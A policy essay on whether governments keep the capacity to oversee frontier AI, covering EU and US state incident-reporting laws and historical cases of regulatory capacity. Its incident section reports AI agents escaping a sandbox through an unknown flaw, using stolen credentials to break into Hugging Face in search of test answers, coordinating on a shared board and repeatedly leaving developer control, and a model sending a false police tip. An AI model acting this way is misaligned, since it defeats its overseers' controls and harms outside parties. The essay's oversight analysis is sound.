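Even the duty to report crashes depends on routine administration. A federal agency needs periodic approval from the White House budget office to collect information, and nobody has to respond if that approval isn't valid. NHTSA received a three-year approval in March 2023 and was asking for its reinstatement in May 2026. A delay in the paperwork could have weakened the duty to report without anyone deciding to end it. NHTSA plans to turn the crash-reporting order into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to drop.

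### A delay and a stronger regulator in Europe

A single European Union regulation relaxed parts of the AI Act and strengthened the office that enforces it. The European Commission proposed this "digital omnibus" in November 2025. It has been in force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The omnibus postpones duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, until 2027 and 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the omnibus also prohibits additional practices, so it is only partly deregulatory. Companies whose generative AI systems were already on the market by August 2026 get more time to label synthetic content, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

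CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, gains a clearer role and wider enforcement powers. National authorities still supervise some excepted cases. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

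On Fukuyama's graph, Europe has increased the state's strength while temporarily narrowing its scope. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The postponement concerns high-risk systems, so providers of the most capable models must still report. But until the postponed rules require the developer of a hiring system to document how it works, an authority that suspects bias will have less to examine. An authority with legal powers may also lack the experts to use them, a worry that Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock discussed about Europe.

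*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), a commentary by Arnold and Llerena from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it. The American government might then learn from European authorities what it no longer requires American companies to tell it directly.

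### What the states require

In the United States, the binding duties to report frontier AI incidents come from the states. Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This second duty also covers unreleased models.

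The act exempts the reports from California's public records law but lets the state pass them to the federal government, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for violations, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

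All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so they share any gaps in the definition. Arnold and Llerena divide it into four categories. Three apply only after harm, such as bodily injury, has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

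A developer therefore has to decide whether its model deceived anyone, and what the episode implies about future disasters, before it knows whether it must report. Officials would often need the report to answer those questions. NHTSA avoids this problem by defining a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A carmaker must report even if the allegation is unverified, and NHTSA's staff then decide whether to investigate.

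### How officials learned about the Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the hacking test. They used stolen credentials, among other methods.

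Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Paganini (2026) summarises Reuters' reconstruction of the dates. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI found evidence in its own logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July and announced it on 21 July. The FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI says Reuters' reporting contains several inaccuracies but has not specified them.

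A 15-day reporting duty could not have produced a faster warning about the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI went public within days of discovering its role. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If a law had required developers to report unexplained behaviour by unreleased models, officials might have been asking questions for weeks before the attack.

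SB 53 did not require even the attack to be reported. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But they doubt that the incident met the law's requirement of increased catastrophic risk. Under either reading, officials have no right to a report. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

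Even a mandatory report might have contained little detail. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Officials would have needed to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company. They would have needed investigative powers to get those answers if OpenAI had refused.

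METR, the private evaluator, obtained some of this detail with OpenAI's permission. Working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, it found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its root causes, including the training that may have encouraged it. The Decoder reports that a full investigation might take months.

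California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could subpoena OpenAI without its permission, and did so in October before suing the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint records that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, and most were not separately confirmed attacks on outsiders. Still, officials learned much more about how common the problem was from this number than from the single announcement in July.

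The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Neither was written for AI. Bonta alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same challenge and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

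The general powers of the attorney general thus did more than the state's new AI reporting law. But the attorney general used them three months after the attack, after it had become public. A subpoena is useful to an official who knows which company to investigate, and a reporting duty is supposed to provide that lead. This is a good reason for the retained-capacity test to count information powers and reporting duties separately.

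### Two other disclosures

Officials can also receive the evidence and fail to recognise it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the risk of catastrophe was remote, so even a stricter version of the state definition might not have covered the incident. A simple duty to notify a public body whenever a model contacts it without authorisation would have been more useful.

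Voluntary disclosure worked better in cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026). NIST could answer quickly because it had people who understood the mathematics. It did not need a reporting duty, because Anthropic had chosen to publish, but if a developer had kept an attack to itself, NIST's experts would have had nothing to assess.

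### What preemption would remove

Federal preemption could end the state duties without changing anything at the federal agencies. If Congress overrode state AI laws and put nothing in their place, developers would no longer have to send incident reports or summaries of internal risks to California. New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audits might disappear before they had produced any reports. The federal government would also lose information that California can now pass on to it.

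The immediate loss of information might be small. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The laws did not capture the summer's best-known incidents, and some states restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena warn that important findings could stay with a state agency that has little ability to act on them.

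But a state with a weak reporting law can improve it. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency adjust the definition of a reportable incident as it learns which events matter. To limit the burden, they would allow periodic, confidential reports for most incidents and reserve urgent deadlines for the worst. Preemption without a replacement would stop states from making these changes.

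The wording would determine how much else it removed. A clause limited to laws written specifically for AI would probably still let Bonta use consumer protection and nuisance law, but one covering any state regulation of AI development might give a company grounds to challenge a suit like his, and perhaps the subpoena that came before it.

Anyone applying the retained-capacity test also has to decide which levels of government to count. Federal law imposes no general duty on frontier developers to report incidents, so preempting state laws would remove the only such duties in the country. A test that counts only federal capacity would show no loss. Counting all levels makes more sense, because ending a developer's duty to report to California gives the federal government no additional information about that developer.

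NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles shows that a government can pursue national uniformity without giving up information. The agency wants to replace a patchwork of state rules, and it presents comprehensive federal crash reporting as part of how to do so. For frontier AI, Representative Obernolte's bill of July 2026 at least mentions reporting in its full name, the "Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). To avoid a gap, Congress would have to keep state reporting duties in force until the first federal reports were due, and give the agency that received those reports the power to ask further questions.

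## Can lost capacity be rebuilt in time? Evidence from other fields

A government might let its AI evaluators go, or accept a gap in its reporting duties, because it expects to restore them when it needs them. Whether that is sensible depends on how fast lost capacity returns (*r* in the worked example). A government that keeps its capacity also depends on officials acting on what they learn once the rules are loose (*a*), which is uncertain. Britain and the United States have kept their AI testing bodies open, so evidence on both questions has to come from older agencies.

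### Staff who left while the law stayed the same

In 2019 the first Trump administration moved most of two Department of Agriculture research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service studies farm and food markets, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards about $2 billion a year in grants. Both agencies kept all their legal duties. Their employees learned the destination in June and had about four months to decide whether to go.

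More than half of the staff left, according to *Agency Relocations* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The department said it wanted to attract well-qualified staff, move closer to farmers and save on rent. The White House budget director, Mick Mulvaney, called the move a "wonderful way" to shrink the federal workforce, according to Government Executive (2022).

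The Interior Department moved the headquarters of its Bureau of Land Management, which manages 245 million acres of public land, to Grand Junction, Colorado, and sent other headquarters posts to offices across the West. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021) reports that 176 people were told to relocate and 41 of them (23%) accepted.

The table shows how far these bodies recovered. It also includes the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995.

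| Body and measure | Before | Worst point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Research Service, permanent staff | 273 (September 2018) | About 150 (July 2020) | 285 (June 2022) |
| National Institute of Food and Agriculture, permanent staff | 288 (September 2018) | About 150 (July 2020) | 323 (June 2022) |
| Bureau of Land Management, headquarters vacancies | 121 (July 2019) | 326 (March 2020) | 142 (May 2021) |
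| Office of Technology Assessment, jobs | About 200 (1995) | None | None (2020) |

The agricultural agencies recovered faster than their critics expected. In February 2021 Kitty Smith Evans, who had once run the Economic Research Service, said the agencies' ability to perform their functions "doesn't exist anymore", according to KCUR's *These research agencies still haven't recovered after they were forced to move* (2021). By that September, two years after the move, GAO found that staffing and output had largely recovered. The research service had 168 economists, three more than before the move, and was producing about as many research reports as it had before. The grant agency's median time to process a competitive grant had risen from 205 days to 235, but the agency then processed the next year's proposals faster than those of any of the previous five years.

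These figures measure quantity and speed, not whether a new economist's report was as good as one by the person she replaced. Most of the staff were new. Before the move, more than 80% of the staff at each agency had worked there for over two years. Afterwards, 66% at the research service and 79% at the grant agency had been there for two years or less. The recovery was also helped by luck, because the pandemic made remote work normal. The grant agency later hired 71 people into permanently remote posts, so part of the rebuilding came from no longer requiring staff to work in Kansas City. Officials also brought back retired employees to cover the gap.

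During the recovery, the loss of managers slowed hiring because too few were left to decide whom to hire. An AI testing body that loses its senior people may likewise rebuild more slowly than one would expect from its total losses. The research service also kept up its regular outlook reports while its other publications fell. Officials said they put the outlook reports first because a statute required them. If Congress required the US institute to report every year on the most capable American models, a shrinking team would probably put that report ahead of work that no law required.

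The Bureau of Land Management did worse. In January 2021 its headquarters still had 18% fewer permanent staff than when the move was announced. The fall in vacancies overstates the recovery, because the bureau had also transferred some headquarters posts to its state offices. Various hiring restrictions, in place since January 2017, also contributed to the loss by making it harder to replace the people who left.

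The bureau's permanent staff stayed at about 8,800 throughout, so a count of the whole workforce would have missed the damage. Managers covered the empty headquarters posts by borrowing people from state offices, which then had fewer people for their own work. GAO interviewed 13 experienced managers, too few to represent the whole bureau. Most said vacancies had delayed policy guidance, and one described an office that made decisions from outdated guidance. The bureau could not say how many posts were vacant across the country or how many people it had on loan.

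In September 2021, just over a year after the move was complete, a new interior secretary announced that the headquarters would return to Washington. This fits the prediction in *Structural Deregulation* that a president's successor has to spend time rebuilding an agency before using it. The experience of the agricultural agencies suggests that an agency can recover from such losses within a few years, provided someone has the will and the money to rebuild it.

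Too few members of Congress wanted to restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had created in 1972 to explain science and technology to legislators. The office produced hundreds of studies. The new Republican majority closed it to save $22 million a year, cutting about 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). The closure was part of a pledge to reduce congressional staff. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* points out, so the office has legally existed for three decades without staff.

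Congress only had to appropriate money to reopen the office. The House included $6 million in its spending bill for fiscal 2020, but the final version contained nothing, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. The sum was small by congressional standards, but the office faced political opposition, some of it decades old. At a hearing that December, a Republican member brought up a 1984 accusation that the office had leaked secrets about President Reagan's missile defence programme.

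Congress rebuilt some of the Office of Technology Assessment's capacity elsewhere. It began to develop technology assessment inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2002, seven years after the original office closed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). The 2020 spending deal added $40 million to GAO's budget, part of it for more science and technology staff. According to Physics Today, GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies have each filled some of the gap. Someone who thinks the original office duplicated other bodies' work can fairly say that Congress lost little. Even so, the replacement took years to start, and legislators who wanted the old office back could not get it even though the law still provided for it. An AI testing body set up under H.R. 9363 could likewise be closed and not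 restored, even if the law still provided for it.

### Looser rules in return for information

Rebuilding matters less if a government never loses its capacity. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, offered the largest investment banks easier rules in exchange for more information. A supporter of the retained-capacity test would have found this bargain attractive.

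A securities firm has to hold a cushion of capital that it can quickly turn into cash. Under the standard rule, it calculates this cushion by subtracting a fixed percentage from the value of each holding to allow for losses. The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) let very large firms work out these deductions with their own mathematical models. A firm had to use its model to estimate the loss that it should exceed in only 1% of ten-day trading periods, then multiply the result by at least three. The SEC expected the deductions would probably be smaller than under the standard rule.

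In return, the firm's parent company had to let the SEC supervise the entire group. It had to report regularly on its finances and risks, document how it managed those risks, and consent to examination. The banks had another reason to agree, because the European Union would have restricted their European business unless an American regulator supervised each group as a whole. Five banks that had no other main regulator joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

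The SEC's capacity grew on paper, but in practice it assigned about 13 people to monitor the five banks, in teams of three, and seven to inspect them, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The SEC approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them. In March 2007 its chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspections to another office. Eighteen months later, that office had no head and had not completed any inspections.

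Bear Stearns ran out of lenders in March 2008 and sold itself to JP Morgan, with support from the Federal Reserve. The SEC's staff had known about many of Bear Stearns's weaknesses, including mortgage holdings above its own internal limits, heavy borrowing, and risk managers who were short of staff and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities. The SEC's inspector general found that the staff made no effort to get the bank to reduce its mortgage holdings or borrowing.

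Another part of the SEC was reviewing the annual report that Bear Stearns had filed in February 2007. The SEC took seven and a half months to send questions about subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers that set off the crisis. The bank got several extensions and answered at the end of January 2008. The second SEC reviewer finished reading the answer on 2 April, about two weeks after the bank's sale.

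The SEC appears to have kept the means to see the danger but failed to act on it. The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and drew no causal link between the collapse and the SEC's supervision. The SEC division in charge of the programme called the audit fundamentally flawed, although it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

The weak supervision that came with the 2004 rule may have done more harm than the rule's looser requirements, although a popular explanation is that the rule let the banks borrow much more than before. In a 2009 report, GAO compared total assets with equity at four of the five banks, leaving out Bear Stearns. Goldman Sachs's ratio was 34.5 to 1 in 1998 and 23.4 to 1 in 2006. Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers also had higher ratios in 1998 than in 2006, and only Morgan Stanley's had increased. All four ratios rose in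 2007. The banks had also faced no simple cap on total borrowing before they joined the programme.

Cox blamed the program's being voluntary. He said in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work" because the banks could leave whenever they liked and no agency had specific legal authority over their parent companies. SEC staff told the inspector general that this made it awkward to press a bank on particular problems. AI testing bodies that rely on voluntary access are in a similar position.

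But other regulators failed even with compulsory powers. The Office of Thrift Supervision had them over IndyMac, a mortgage lender that failed in 2008. The Treasury's inspector general found that the office had given IndyMac satisfactory ratings for years despite known concerns, and that it acted late when the lender's capital first appeared to fall below the minimum. Bear Stearns met the SEC's capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed. Its supervisors could see signs of trouble but found no breach of the requirements, probably because the standards were too weak. An AI developer could be in the same situation if its model passed every agreed test but the tests measured the wrong thing.

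According to SEC staff, the programme's reviews did lead four of the five banks to revise their capital calculations. Supervisors apparently found it easier to get a bank to correct a calculation than to give up a profitable line of business. Something similar may be true of AI. Developers have fixed vulnerabilities that government testers found, but no tester has yet had to persuade a developer to abandon a finished model.

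### Leaving the checks to the companies

Governments sometimes keep a rule but let the companies that must follow it check their own compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it could never employ enough engineers to review every component. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX.

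The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down if a reading from a single sensor showed that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that the company had withheld important information from the agency. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests knew about the test and did not report it.

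Delegation was only part of the explanation, because the FAA had certified many safe aircraft this way. Boeing was also under commercial pressure to avoid costly pilot training and to catch up with a rival aircraft from Airbus. But delegation made the concealment more damaging. The FAA still had engineers and the legal power to refuse a certificate, yet it did not fully understand the software it was certifying. After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and took over the job itself. It could do this quickly because its own inspectors still knew how, but regaining a detailed understanding of new designs takes longer.

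*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a regulator of digital systems can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has been. The argument is theoretical, but the 737 MAX is a practical example from a field whose engineering standards are far more settled than AI's. The White House accord of September 2026 goes further than the FAA did, because nobody who checks a company under it acts for the government.

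Britain went further with fire safety when it privatised the Building Research Establishment, a government laboratory since the 1920s, in 1997. The laboratory continued to advise ministers under contract, while manufacturers paid it to test their products. In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in its final report, published in September 2024, that the laboratory's tests of external walls were unprofessional and lacked scientific rigour. In 2014, for example, an insulation manufacturer added fire-resisting boards to a test wall to help it pass, and the laboratory's report did not mention them. This is a precedent for Ball's fear that private AI evaluators would face conflicts of interest.

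Privatisation explains only part of the failure. The inquiry traced the laboratory's poor work back to 1991, six years before the sale, and also found deliberate dishonesty among manufacturers. The government had a very clear warning in 2001, when panels of the type later used on Grenfell Tower burned violently in a large test, but it neither published the result nor tightened its guidance. The inquiry found that, years later, the responsible department was so committed to deregulation that it ignored or delayed even matters of life and death, and that it had left the fire guidance largely to one official with too little supervision.

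Keeping the laboratory in public ownership might have produced more honest tests, but the 2001 result was honest and had no effect. A supporter of the retained-capacity test could reply that a department which relies on one official for its fire guidance has already lost its expertise. That reply is reasonable for the years before the fire but less convincing for 2001, when someone with no training in fire science could have understood the result.

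### Fewer rules and safer flights

Airline deregulation is the best historical case for the retained-capacity test. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, and many people feared that competition would push airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. The FAA kept its inspectors, its power to ground aircraft and its authority to write new safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency without regulatory powers, continued to investigate accidents and publish its findings.

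Flying became much safer over the following decades, even as passenger numbers grew several times over. No American passenger airline had a crash with large loss of life between February 2009, when a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, killing 50 people, and January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67.

Deregulation and the decision to keep the FAA may not have caused this improvement. Accident rates were already falling before 1978, because jets were more reliable than piston aircraft and crews had better radar and warning systems. Safety also improved in countries that kept controlling fares. The record is strong evidence that a government can drop one kind of rule without endangering what another kind protects, but weaker evidence that retained staff were the reason safety held up. Nobody can observe an American airline industry that lost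 both its fare regulator and its safety inspectors.

Commuter airlines provide better evidence on that point. After deregulation in 1978, the large airlines gave up many short routes. Small carriers took them over with propeller aircraft that had to meet less demanding safety rules, and these carriers had more accidents. In 1995 the FAA required most of them to follow the same standards as the large airlines. It could identify the problem and write the new rule because it still had accident data, specialists and legal authority. But the rule came 17 years after deregulation, and a delay that long would do more harm in AI, which changes faster.

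The comparison with AI is weaker still because Congress removed economic rules for airlines in 1978 and left the safety rules alone, whereas a government that repeals a requirement to test frontier models is removing a safety rule. The closest aviation equivalent would be to stop certifying aircraft but keep employing the engineers who had certified them, and no major aviation regulator has tried that.

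The best-documented cases are also a biased sample. Official inquiries follow disasters, so they describe in detail the times when supervisors failed to act. When a supervisor phones a bank or an airline and gets a problem fixed, there is usually no inquiry and often no public record. An estimate of *a* based only on inquiry reports would therefore be too low.

### How far AI differs

The agricultural agencies could replace their economists within two years partly because American universities train many economists and the government can offer them competitive salaries. AI evaluators are scarcer, and companies such as OpenAI pay them much more than the government does. The agricultural agencies could also call on retired staff, but AI evaluation is too young a field to have many retired experts, and most former government evaluators would probably be working for a company they would have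 to test.

On the other hand, an AI testing team is small and does not need decades of institutional memory. The British and American institutes both built skilled teams within little more than a year. AI testing bodies are too new to have staff with ten years' service, whose loss would badly hurt a land management agency. With enough money and a government that experts wanted to work for, a new team might run useful tests in less time than the agricultural agencies needed.

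Lost capacity is harder to rebuild in AI because the technology changes so quickly. Lionel Tarassenko estimates that 12 months amount to three generations of frontier models, so a two-year recovery would span six. The economists who arrived in Kansas City could resume their predecessors' work on crop prices roughly where it had stopped. An AI evaluation team that restarted after two years would find many of the old tests too easy to be informative, and it would have missed the models that showed how the dangerous abilities were developing.

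The time available to rebuild may be shorter still. Suppose a government has no evaluators, and a developer announces that its newest closed model can break into well-protected networks. If the British institute's measured gap between closed and open-weight models holds, anyone may be able to download a similar model about half a year later. A government that rebuilt at the agricultural agencies' pace would be ready a year and a half too late. To be ready in time, it would have to recruit about four times as fast, in an emergency, while competing with AI companies for the same people.

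That comparison is rough. A government could borrow specialists from its intelligence agencies or ask an ally to run the tests, and it doesn't need a complete team to give a first warning. The reserve corps that Winter and Bullock propose would also help. But each of these shortcuts depends on capacity that somebody has kept, whether in another agency, in another country or among people who have agreed to be called up.

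Fast change also makes it harder to act in time, even for a government that has kept its evaluators. Two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed in June 2007, about nine months before the bank itself, and the SEC did not finish reading the bank's answers to its questions in that time. At Tarassenko's rate, nine months is about two generations of frontier models, so an AI testing body that took as long to follow up a worrying result would be asking about a model its developer had already replaced.
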